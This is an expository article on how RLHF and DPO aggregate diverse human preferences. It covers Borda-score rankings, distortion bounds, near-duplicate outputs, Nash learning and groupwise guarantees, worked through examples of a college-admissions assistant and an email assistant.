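The college-admissions assistant shows what a ranking by win rates can miss. Give each high-income student a utility of 1 for an answer without the Pell Grant information and 0 for an answer with it. Give each low-income student 0 without it and 10 with it. If 80% of the students are high-income, the average utilities are

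- without the information: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8
- with the information: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2

As before, average utility favours including the information, but if every student picks the answer they prefer, 80% of the comparisons favour the answer without it. With only two answers, the fitted model can match this win rate exactly, so it scores the answer without the information higher by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If the information were worth 1,000 to each low-income student, the average utility of including it would be 200, but the fitted gap would still be ln 4.

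Less reliable labellers can improve this objective, because the inconsistency in people's choices reflects how much they care. Perfectly consistent choices remove that information. Suppose the chance that a person picks one answer over another is σ(β × the difference in that person's utilities), where β is the person's choice sharpness, which is higher the more reliably they pick what they prefer. At β = 0.1, high-income students choose the answer without the information only 52.5% of the time, because they barely care, while low-income students choose the answer with it 73% of the time. The pooled share for leaving it out is then 0.8 × 0.525 + 0.2 × 0.27, or about 47%, so the fitted model scores the answer that includes it higher. At β = 1, the share is 58%, and the fitted model scores the answer that leaves it out higher.

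### The winner depends on what else was compared

With two outputs, the Borda winner is simply the majority's choice. With three or more, the fit can go against the majority as well.

Suppose the email assistant offers three drafts. Draft A is two lines long, draft B is a full-length letter, and draft C is a clumsier version of B. Sixty percent of users want short emails and rank the drafts A, B, C. The other 40% want full letters and rank them B, C, A.

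| Draft | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short) | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B (full) | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C (clumsy) | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Suppose users compare three drafts. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C every time. The model that best fits these comparisons gives B the highest score, about 0.3 above A and 1.5 above C. B leads because it always beats C, which has no bearing on whether users prefer A or B. The model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, when the actual figure is 40%, and that B beats C 82% of the time, when the actual figure is 100%. These two errors cancel in B's average win rate. If the developer had left out C, A would have scored higher than B.

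The fit can fail to rank outputs by average utility even when a majority prefers the output with the higher average in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with another example, in which output *a* is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, *b* is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and *c* is worth 2 to everyone. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and the majority agrees with that order in every pair. But because 90% of people prefer *b* to *c*, *b* has a Borda score of 0.65, against 0.6 for *a*, so the fit puts *b* first.

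DPO has the same dependence. Its implied score for an output is how far training has raised that output's probability relative to the reference model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved that with enough data these increases put outputs in the order of their Borda scores, weighted by how often each rival was sampled. They give an example with two equally common types of user, whose choice sharpness is 1:

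| Output | Utility to first type | Utility to second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose X and Y come up equally often and Z makes up 2% of the sampled outputs. DPO then favours Y, which also has the highest average utility. If Z makes up 4% instead, DPO favours X. Such a small change is enough because Y wins only 50.2% of direct comparisons with X. More labels would not prevent this reversal, because the example already assumes unlimited data. Halving the choice sharpness also reverses the order of X and Y when all three outputs are equally common.

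To see how often sampling matters with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each answer option and calculated Borda rankings under different sampling weights. Changing the weights could alter the ranking on 306 questions (20%) and the top option on 136. For half of the affected questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability from some options to others was enough. These were survey answers that nobody compared in pairs, so the 20% is only a rough guide to what happens with chatbot outputs.

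In practice, the outputs used for comparison often come from the model that the developer is training. An output then gets a high score for beating what the model already tends to write. Stanford's online textbook chapter *Aggregation* warns that labelling pipelines may also oversample long or controversial outputs, and that different groups of annotators may label different pairs. The chapter describes DPO as raising each output's probability in proportion to its Borda score, which is a stronger claim than Shirali and colleagues proved. With the three email drafts, B's Borda score is 1.17 times A's, but at a penalty weight λ of 1, training would raise B's probability by 1.36 times as much as A's.

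### Near-duplicate outputs

A language model often writes the same answer in several wordings. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that adding such near-duplicates can change which answer a Bradley–Terry fit ranks first, even when nobody's preferences have changed.

Their proof uses three outputs and three types of user. Output *a* beats *b* 64% of the time, *b* beats *c* 64% of the time, and *c* beats *a* 55% of the time. The Borda scores are about 0.55 for *a*, 0.50 for *b* and 0.45 for *c*, so *a* wins. Adding an exact copy of *c* gives *b* a second rival that it usually beats and *a* a second rival that it usually loses to. The scores become 0.51 for *a* and 0.55 for *b*, so *b* wins.

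Including several versions of an output can also raise its rank. If the email assistant offered four wordings of the short draft A, each would tie with the other three and still beat B and C 60 to 40. Each would have a Borda score of 0.54, and B's would fall from 0.7 to 0.52, so the short draft would now win because the assistant had written more versions of it.

Procaccia and colleagues also tested the effect on text. They used a language model to write answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and simulate three kinds of annotator, who weighted food, art and romance differently. A reward model trained on the original answers gave its highest average score to those about romance. After the researchers added near-duplicates, answers about art scored highest. The researchers say that ordinary descriptions of Paris might not fall into such distinct categories. The test shows that the problem can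 occur in a neural network, but it used one prompt and simulated annotators, and it doesn't measure how common the problem is.

Their remedy is to give less weight to comparisons between outputs that have close neighbours. They represent each output as a point in space, with similar texts close together, and weight it by the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other output. When a near-duplicate appears, it and the original split roughly the weight that the original had before. In the Paris test, adding the duplicates hardly changed the weighted scores. Halpern and colleagues point out that the developer still has to decide which texts count as similar. Two emails that differ only in the word "not" might be close together in that space but mean opposite things.

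### When the ranking does match average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which the fit does rank outputs by average utility. Each person's utility for an output is the average across people plus that person's deviation from that average. The two rankings agree if the deviations for different outputs are independent and have the same distribution, and if a mild technical condition holds that rules out gaps in the distribution around zero.

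To see why, suppose *a* has a higher average utility than *b*. Since the deviations have the same distribution, *a*'s utilities have the same distribution as *b*'s, but shifted upwards. So *a* wins against any third output at least as often as *b* does. *a* also wins more than half of its direct comparisons with *b*, because the two would split them evenly if their average utilities were equal. *a* therefore has the higher Borda score.

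The college example violates this condition. Utilities range from 0 to 10 for the answer with the grant information and from 0 to 1 for the answer without it. The deviations are also linked, because the students who gain from one answer lose from the other.

Independence is a strong assumption about real users, because it means that someone who likes one short email more than most people do is no more likely than anyone else to favour the next one. That describes momentary lapses of judgement well, but it excludes the stable tastes that make users' preferences differ. Independence is sufficient but not necessary, so the two rankings can agree without it. Shirali and colleagues relabelled chatbot conversations as if the labellers were three types of user, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. A reward model trained on the pooled labels agreed with average utility on 89.6%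 of test pairs.

### The case for discounting strong preferences

When people choose consistently, the Borda score of an output *a* can also be read as the share of other outputs that a person ranks below *a*, averaged over everyone. A user who values three drafts at 0, 1 and 100 therefore has the same influence as one who values them at 0, 1 and 2. Siththaranjan and colleagues express this with a formula that converts each person's utilities to percentiles before averaging them.

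They point out that this can be a merit, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Suppose 5% of users would gain 100 units of utility if the assistant ranted about their political opponents, and the other 95% would lose 3 units each. The average effect of ranting is 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 3, a gain of 2.15, so a developer who maximised average utility would have the assistant rant. A model fitted to pooled comparisons would learn not to rant, because 95% of users prefer that. The arithmetic does not distinguish the 5% from the low-income students who need the grant information. To treat the two groups differently, a developer has to judge whose strong preferences deserve weight, and the comparisons do not contain that judgement.

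The Borda score also favours outputs that most people find acceptable, which Shirali and colleagues call "mediocrity promotion". In their example, one third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value them at 0, 1 and 4, and the last third value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1, but the medium summary has the highest Borda score. It beats each of the others two-thirds of the time if people always choose the summary they value more, but only 50.3% of the time at β = 1, where choices are less consistent. In one of the Pew questions, on whether people would consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, the option with the highest Borda score was no political group's favourite.

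Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. The long summary is useless to two-thirds of users, whereas the medium one has some value for everyone, so a developer who wanted to leave nobody with a useless summary would also choose the medium one.

People can still game the result when each person's influence is limited. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that labellers can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example with three email drafts, the 60% who want the short draft A get B instead when they answer honestly. If they pretend to prefer the clumsy draft C to B, B's Borda score falls from 0.7 to 0.4, C's rises to 0.5, and A wins with 0.6.

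### How a 60% preference becomes near-uniform behaviour

Suppose 60% of users prefer a short draft to a long one and these are the only two outputs. The fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, which still records a close contest. Putting this gap into the exact solution of the RLHF objective gives

$$\text{trained odds} = \text{reference odds} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

How often the assistant writes the short draft depends on the penalty weight λ and on how often the reference model already wrote it:

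| λ | Reference model writes it 50% of the time | Reference model writes it 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |

Without a penalty, the assistant would write only the short draft, so the 40% who prefer the long draft would never see it. The result would be the same if only 1% preferred the long draft. Halpern and colleagues note that for longer lists, too, all the probability goes to the Borda winner when there is no penalty.

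The pull towards the reference model softens this effect, but it draws the assistant towards how often the reference model writes each draft, which may have little to do with how users are split. At λ = 1, the assistant reproduces the 60–40 split only if the reference model wrote both drafts equally often. If the reference model wrote the short draft 90% of the time, the trained assistant would write it 93% of the time. In the extreme case, which *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls preference collapse, an output that the reference model almost never produces stays almost absent, however many labellers prefer it. The paper reports this in experiments with two early open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

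*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes the amplification of majority preferences to the penalty, which uses a single weight, λ, both to keep the model close to the reference model and to keep its outputs varied. A developer who lowers λ to let the model move further from the reference model therefore also makes its outputs less varied. The paper proposes a method that weights the two effects separately, so that the developer can let the model move further from the reference model and still keep its outputs varied.

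An assistant that matches the users' split satisfies fewer people on any single request than one that always follows the majority. If 60% of users prefer short drafts and the assistant always writes them, 60% of users get the draft they prefer. If it writes a short draft 60% of the time at random, the chance that a user gets the preferred draft is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. But mixing spreads the unwanted drafts more evenly across users. Over ten requests, a user who wants long drafts can expect four from the mixed assistant and none from the one that always writes short drafts.

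## How far can the pooled objective fall short of what users want on average?

Counting how many users get the draft they prefer gives every disappointed user equal weight, whether the draft slightly annoys them or is useless to them. Average utility also reflects the size of each disappointment. The Borda theorem shows which output a pooled reward model ranks first, but not how much average utility users lose when that output is the wrong one, or which users' preferences the model has underweighted.

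### Whose preferences count for less

In a simplified setting, *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) works out whose wishes a pooled fit discounts. Each output has a list of features, such as an email's brevity and cheerfulness. Each user has a list of weights, θ, for how much they value one unit of each feature. A user's utility for an output is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that user's weight for it, so average utility uses the average of everyone's weights.

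A pooled Bradley–Terry fit also produces a single list of weights. If the feature differences between compared outputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero, that list is proportional to

$$\text{average over users of } w(\theta)\,\theta, \qquad w(\theta) = \text{average over comparisons of } p(1-p)$$

where *p* is the chance that the user picks the first output. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when the user is equally likely to pick either output, and close to zero when the choice is nearly certain. The fit therefore gives least weight to the users whose choices are most certain, who are often the ones who care most.

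Suppose the utility gap between two compared drafts is typically about 1 for one user and about 5 for another, so their values of *w* are 0.207 and 0.075. The second user's preferences are five times as strong, but they influence the fit only 5 × 0.075/0.207, or 1.8, times as much. Preferences ten times as strong as the first user's would have 1.9 times the influence, and no preferences, however strong, would have twice the influence. Because *w* shrinks only about as fast as preferences grow, the users who care most keep a limited influence. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that the fit ignores these users in the limit.

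An example in the paper's appendix shows how this skews the result. Half the users value brevity at 2 per unit and cheerfulness at −1, while the other half value them at 0 and 1. The average values are therefore 1 for brevity and 0 for cheerfulness. But the first half have stronger preferences, so their choices are more certain and their *w* is lower (0.141 against 0.207). As a result, the pooled fit assigns cheerfulness nearly a quarter of the value it assigns brevity, and the assistant adds cheerfulness that has no value on average.

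A case with only two options shows how the fit can get the order wrong. Suppose 70% of users gain 1 from an option, compared with leaving it out, and 30% lose 3. The average effect is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3, or −0.2, so the assistant should leave it out. With a choice sharpness of 1, the option's share of the comparisons is

$$0.7 \times \sigma(1) + 0.3 \times \sigma(-3) = 0.512 + 0.014 = 52.6\%$$

The fit gives the option a positive score of about 0.1. If the minority lost 100 instead of 3, the average effect would be −29.3, but the option would still win 51.2% of comparisons. The minority already chose against it 95% of the time, so a larger loss could hardly change their labels.

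### Following the majority on each pair

The ordinary training loss rewards a model for predicting what percentage of people choose each output. Aouad and colleagues propose a different loss, the sign estimator, which uses only the order of the scores and is lowest when the chosen output ranks above the rejected one in as many comparisons as possible. If 60% of users choose draft A over draft B, the sign estimator ranks A higher because that agrees with 60% of the labels instead of 40%. In the earlier example with three drafts, the Borda winner was the full-length letter B, but the sign estimator would put the short draft A first because a majority prefers it to each of the others.

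The majority's choice need not have the higher average utility, so Aouad and colleagues add the assumption that users' preferences are symmetric around the average. For every user who favours one output over another by some amount more than average, another favours it by the same amount less than average. If two outputs have equal average utility, these deviations cancel out and each output wins half the comparisons. Raising one output's average utility shifts everyone towards it, so it wins more than half. Under this assumption, the majority therefore prefers the output with the higher average utility.

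This assumption is easier to meet than Siththaranjan and colleagues' condition for the Borda ranking, which excluded stable tastes. It allows them as long as they are balanced around the average. The standard economic model of varied tastes, in which users' weights follow a normal distribution, meets the assumption. So does the example with brevity and cheerfulness, where the sign estimator would correctly estimate the value of cheerfulness as zero given enough labels.

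The sign estimator doesn't help in the two-option case. The option that users like less on average wins 52.6% of comparisons, so the sign estimator also scores it higher. Symmetry fails because 70% of users are 1.2 above the average and 30% are 2.8 below it. Like that 30%, the students who need the Pell Grant information are a small group with a large stake, so they would also lose out under the sign estimator.

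Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated users, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers, GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated user was to prefer one answer to the other. The researchers fitted weights to each user's choices and treated the average of those weights as the truth. They measured the angle between this average and each method's estimate, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means the two are unrelated. The angle was 63° with the ordinary fit and 41° with the sign estimator. The ordinary fit disagreed with the population's average preferences on 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator on 8%. When the researchers made the differences between users about 3.5 times as large (twelve times the variance), disagreement was 18% with the ordinary fit and 11% with the sign estimator.

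The researchers did not impose symmetry on these users, so the method can help even when its assumption does not hold exactly. But one language model simulated all 200 users, and two users' choice probabilities differed by only about 10 percentage points on a typical pair. Real users may differ more, and their differences may be less symmetric.

Under the method's assumptions, the guaranteed bound on its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many labels. Finding the best scores exactly is also computationally hard, because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the number of correctly ordered pairs unchanged. Aouad and colleagues therefore used a smooth approximation and sharpened it during training.

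### Measuring the loss

The two-option case shows that average utility can fall, but not how far it can fall across all possible groups of users. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with distortion, a concept from voting theory. They put every user's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. For a given population, they divide the highest achievable average utility by the average utility that a training method delivers. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all populations. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the highest possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means that it could deliver as little as half of that.

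Classical voting theory assumes that people always choose the option they value more, and the Borda rule's distortion is then infinite. Gölz and colleagues instead assume that each user chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model with that user's own utilities and a shared choice sharpness β. They proved that, if each user gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \times \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

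Without a penalty or limit that keeps the trained model close to the reference model, RLHF always gives the Borda winner, and its distortion is at most the square of this expression.

| Choice sharpness β | Chance of choosing an output worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for the Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
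| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Both limits rise with β because more consistent choices reveal less about how strongly people feel.

### Why no method can avoid some loss

The proof constructs a population whose comparisons contain no useful information. Suppose the college-admissions assistant has 100 possible answers to a question about costs, and only one explains the Pell Grant. Just under 20% of students value that answer at 1 and the other 99 at 0. The remaining students value the grant answer at 0 and each of the other 99 at 0.1.

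At β = 5, the low-income students choose the grant answer over any other 99.3% of the time, while the other students choose it 38% of the time. Across all students, the grant answer wins 50% of its comparisons. The students have no preference among the other answers, so comparisons between those also split evenly.

Each label is therefore a coin flip, whichever of the 100 answers explains the grant. However many labels the developer collects, a method can find the grant answer only by luck. That answer has an average utility of 0.199, and each of the others has 0.080. A method that guesses delivers about 0.081, less than half of what was achievable. With more answers and smaller stakes for the majority, the ratio of the best achievable average utility to what guessing delivers rises towards 2.53.

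The shortfall arises because the logistic curve flattens as the utility gap grows. A gap of 0.1 moves a student's choice probability 12 percentage points away from an even split, while a gap ten times as large moves it 49 points, only about four times as far. The labels therefore reflect the strength of preferences to some extent, but strong preferences still count for less than they should.

If each user gives several comparisons, a method could identify users who repeatedly choose the same unusual answer. Gölz and colleagues prove that the same limit still applies to any method that rarely picks an answer that loses to every other answer by majority vote. Their proof adjusts the population so that the valuable answer narrowly loses each of these votes. RLHF and most well-regarded voting rules avoid such answers, so the limit applies to them.

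### How RLHF can do exponentially worse

RLHF can do much worse when a limit keeps the trained model close to the reference model. Gölz and colleagues' example has three outputs, which could be three kinds of email. Suppose a developer collects comparisons mostly of polished letters written by a strong model. The developer then uses these labels to train a small model that can write only plain notes and notes full of emojis. At β = 5, the users could look like this:

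| Output | Utility to 97% of users | Utility to 3% of users | Average utility | Wins against a letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished letter | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |
| Plain note | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| Emoji note | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |

Both kinds of note nearly always lose to a letter, but the emoji note loses slightly less often because the 3% almost always choose it. The plain note would beat the emoji note in 71% of direct comparisons. But if letters come up 150 times as often as either note, only about one in 300 comparisons involving a note is between the two notes. The reward model can't match all three win rates with one score per output, so it fits the common comparisons best and scores the emoji note higher.

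This would do no harm if the small model could write letters, because letters get the highest score. Since it can't, training makes it write only emoji notes. These give users an average utility of 0.03, about one-sixth of the 0.194 that plain notes would have given.

The loss grows exponentially with choice sharpness. In a similar example at β = 10, only two in every 10,000 users are emoji lovers, and the best achievable average utility is about 500 times what RLHF delivers. Gölz and colleagues also proved that the loss has no upper limit at any choice sharpness if the two outputs in a pair are not drawn independently, for instance because a developer deliberately pairs certain outputs.

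### Learning from a game between two policies

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced a method that trains a preference model instead of giving each output a score. Given a prompt and two answers, the model estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. It can record that people usually prefer plain notes to emoji notes, regardless of how either compares with letters.

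Training then works like a game between two policies. A policy assigns a probability to each possible answer to each prompt. Each policy produces an answer, and its payoff is the chance that a person prefers that answer to its opponent's. The developer looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither side can gain by changing only its own policy. The rules are the same for both sides, so an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time on average against every opponent. When the trained model must stay close to the reference model, the same limit applies to both policies.

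With the three email drafts, the equilibrium policy always writes the short draft A, because 60% of users prefer it to each of the others. With only the two kinds of note available, it always writes the plain one.

Sometimes no single output beats or ties with all the others. In Procaccia and colleagues' example of near-duplicates, a majority prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. The equilibrium policy outputs *a* and *c* 42% of the time each and *b* 15%. If the developer adds an exact copy of *c*, the two copies share its 42% and the probabilities of *a* and *b* stay the same. Under the Bradley–Terry fit, adding the same copy changed the highest-scoring output from *a* to *b*.

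Voting theorists call this equilibrium a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues explain that, for one prompt with a short list of answers and no penalty, Nash learning gives exactly this lottery, which a standard linear program can compute. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that Nash learning still reaches the maximal lottery when some people like two answers equally, if they choose between them at random. That assumption is more plausible when the developer shuffles the order of the answers.

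Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning has the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per user. The proof uses two slopes of the logistic curve. The steepest is *L* = ¼, at the middle. The average slope between 0 and β is ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β. For a user with utilities *u*(*x*) and *u*(*y*),

$$P(x \text{ beats } y) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \beta\,\big(L\,u(x) - \ell\,u(y)\big)$$

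If the user prefers *x*, the steepest slope limits how far the chance can rise above 50%. If the user prefers *y*, the average slope sets the minimum amount it must fall below 50%. The inequality holds in both cases, and still holds after averaging over users and the answers each policy gives.

Now let *x* come from the equilibrium policy and *y* from the policy with the highest average utility. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time, so the left-hand side is zero or more. Therefore *L* times the equilibrium policy's average utility is at least ℓ times the highest achievable average. The highest average is then at most *L*/ℓ times the equilibrium policy's average, which matches the lower limit that applies to every method. At β = 5, *L*/ℓ is 0.25/0.0987, or 2.53.

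This guarantee holds for any reference model and any limit on how far the trained model can move from it. It also doesn't depend on how often each pair comes up, as long as every pair comes up sometimes and the developer has enough labels. In the email example, the developer would need to collect enough of the rare comparisons between the two kinds of note.

A policy with the best possible guarantee can still choose badly. If an option gives 70% of users a gain of 1 and the other 30% a loss of 3, it lowers average utility by 0.2. Nash learning also chooses this option, because it wins 52.6% of comparisons. In the example with three email drafts, Nash learning never gives a long email to the 40% of users who want one.

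### The reply that RLHF is usually close to the best possible

The email example depends on a large mismatch between the outputs people compared and the outputs the small model can write. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) argue that this mismatch causes the exponential loss and that RLHF does not generally perform so badly. One of them, Nika Haghtalab, also co-wrote the earlier paper with Gölz.

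They study a version of RLHF that clips extreme fitted scores before training the language model. They measure mismatch by a number *B*, an upper bound on the difference between the logarithm of an output's frequency in the comparisons and the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × *B*. Because *B* is logarithmic, an output a million times more common in the comparisons than in the reference model's writing gives a *B* of only about 14.

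When the compared outputs come from the reference model itself, there is no mismatch, and distortion grows in proportion to β alone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the conditions for this result: β must be at least 1, the reward model needs unlimited comparisons, and each output in a pair must be drawn independently. Under these conditions, RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, so it could still lose several times as much as Nash learning in the worst case.

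The large gap in the email example depends on an extreme mismatch. The small model could not write letters, and the limit on training was just loose enough to let it give up one kind of note completely. If the model had instead written one letter in every million drafts before training, training under the same limit would raise letters to about 7% of its output, because they score far higher than either kind of note. Most of the permitted change would go towards writing more letters, and the model would still write nearly as many plain notes as emoji notes. The best achievable average utility would then be only about 1.2 times what RLHF achieves, compared with 6.5 times in the original example.

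The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF does not usually fail just because users disagree. This is reassuring for developers who collect comparisons of their own model's answers, but less so for those who reuse an old dataset to train a model that writes very differently. Even when the compared answers resemble the model's own, the result concerns only the average across all users.

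### Guarantees for groups of users

An average can hide which users lose out. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate each user's gain or loss, again assuming that utilities are weighted sums of features. It summarises everything a trained model does as a list of numbers, called the model's impact, that measure how far its choices favour each feature. A user's gain or loss is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the user's weight for that feature. The calculation needs an estimate of each user's weights, which anonymous pooled labels do not provide.

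In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues extended the distortion guarantee from the whole population to groups within it. Their method requires knowing which groups each user belongs to, so it suits an assistant whose users have accounts. If the groups don't overlap, the developer can run Nash learning separately for each one. But groups can overlap. For example, a student may come from a low-income family, live in a rural area and be the first in the family to attend college. With ten overlapping groups there are up to 1,024 combinations, and many would contain too few students to train on.

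Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback, avoids splitting the data in this way. It keeps a set of answer probabilities and a weight for each group. A student who belongs to three groups gets answers drawn from a weighted mixture of those groups' probabilities. After the student compares two answers, the method makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely in all three groups. It also gives more weight to a group whose probabilities would have done better than the mixture. The final policy averages the policies from every round of training.

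The method needs only one comparison per user. With enough comparisons, every group named in advance gets the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. At β = 5, each group's average utility is at least 39% (1/2.53) of what the best single policy for that group would give it. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it also grows as the smallest group gets smaller. A group that makes up 1% of users needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 10%.

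The guarantee is much better for a group whose members agree. If nearly all of them share a favourite answer and the limit on training allows the model to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1. Low-income students who all want the grant information would then reliably get it. But the developer must name the group before training and know which students belong to it. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, the worst case is no better than before.

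Brodkey and colleagues tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They turned each person's ratings into a single comparison for training, and used the ratings of people left out of training to measure utility. The six overlapping groups included everyone, along with groups based on characteristics such as age, coffee expertise and having children. A second test used ratings of six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", which Claude Haiku 4.5 produced while playing 16 different personas. For each method, the table gives the average distortion in whichever group did worst:

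| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely, with no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, Nash learning raised the population's average utility but lowered it for several groups, so the worst-off group would have done better with a coffee picked at random. In the sky test, random choice did badly because two of the six answers were factually wrong. The researchers chose the coffee groups partly by judgement after looking at a sample of the data, so other groupings could show a smaller benefit.

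### From worst cases to deployed systems

A distortion of 2.53 means that some possible population would get only 39% of the utility it could have had. The users of a deployed assistant won't necessarily lose that much. In the coffee and sky tests, people always chose the option they had rated higher, with ties broken at random. The theory gives no guarantee for such consistent choices, yet the groupwise method lost less than 10% of the achievable utility. At β = 4 its guarantee is 2.07, and the worst coffee group had a distortion of 1.09. But these tests kept every method fairly close to an equal mixture of the options, which limited how badly any of them could do.

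If each user gives one anonymous comparison, developers can't guarantee a distortion below the lower limit for every population by collecting more labels or changing the training method. They would need either a different kind of data or an assumption about the users, such as the symmetry that Aouad and colleagues assume.

The limit depends on how reliably users pick the output they prefer, which pooled labels don't directly show. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a user might pick the worst output over the best in 1 of 100 choices. That gives a β of about 4.6 and a limit of 2.34, which they consider reasonable for a worst case. If users made that mistake in 1 of 20,000 choices, the limit would be about 5.

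Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on what counts as zero utility. In the college example, the grant answer was worthless to most students and the other answers were worthless to the rest. If every answer were instead worth at least 0.5 to every user, no method could have a distortion above 2, even one that picked answers at random. The worst cases are therefore more relevant to questions where a wrong answer is useless than to minor differences in style.

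Other assumptions about users lead to quite different limits. In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) assume that people report accurate rankings, so a method cannot infer how strongly they feel from inconsistent choices. They also assume that utility is a weighted sum of *d* features, with non-negative weights that add up to 1 for each user. The best method that can choose at random then has distortion that grows with the square root of *d*. If a method cannot choose at random, its distortion grows at least as fast as *d*². Adding more outputs does not worsen these limits.

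Gölz and colleagues also treat each prompt separately and assume that the model can learn the best answer to each one. A deployed model has to infer people's preferences on one prompt from their choices on others, which can add further losses.

Similar problems affect public rankings of AI models. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model could therefore be much less useful on average than one ranked below it. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, and Gölz and colleagues proved that the loss in average usefulness has no upper limit under some ways of choosing which models to compare. They did not measure whether the published rankings were wrong, which would have required knowing how useful each answer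 was to the person who asked. Brodkey and colleagues could measure the loss in their coffee test because people had rated every coffee, but a developer who has only comparisons can't do the same.

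## Can pooled data reveal that users want different things?

A developer who cannot measure how much users lose often cannot even tell from anonymous comparisons whether those users want different things.

Suppose the email assistant offers a short draft A, a medium draft B and a long draft C, and its users are one of these groups:

- *Polarised*: half rank the drafts A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A.
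- *Mixed*: all six possible orders are equally common.
- *Indifferent*: nobody cares which draft they get, so everyone picks at random.

In all three groups, users split 50–50 on every pair of drafts. Yet nobody in the polarised group ranks B first, while a third of the mixed group does. The polarised users need two kinds of draft, the mixed users need three, and the indifferent users would be happy with any.

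Win rates don't provide enough numbers to work out how common each preference ranking is in a population. Three drafts have three pairwise win rates, but users can rank them in six ways, and describing how common each ranking is takes five numbers (the sixth follows from the rest). Five drafts have 10 win rates, but describing the rankings takes 119 numbers. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this also limits the choice of voting rule. A developer can work out Borda and Copeland winners from win rates, but not which output the most users rank first.

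Win rates can rule out some mixes of preferences. If 70% of people choose A over B, 70% choose B over C, and everyone follows a consistent ranking, then at least 40% must rank the drafts A, B, C. Win rates can also show that no single set of scores fits the choices. In the earlier example, a short draft beat both a full letter and a clumsy copy of it 60% of the time, while the letter beat the copy every time. One person who follows the Bradley–Terry model with fixed utilities would not produce these win rates. But one person whose taste changes from day to day could, so the misfit does not prove that people differ. A good fit does not prove that people agree either, because equal scores fit the polarised group perfectly.

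### Why more comparisons do not help

Siththaranjan and colleagues' Theorem 3.4 states that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. Their proof needs only two outputs. Suppose an assistant can end an email with or without a joke, and leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, the joke is worth 3 to half the users and −1 to the other half, so its average utility is 1. In another, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so its average utility is −1. If users always choose the option they value more, they choose the joke in half the comparisons in both populations. Any method that gives one definite ranking for each dataset therefore ranks the joke the same way for both populations, and is wrong about at least one.

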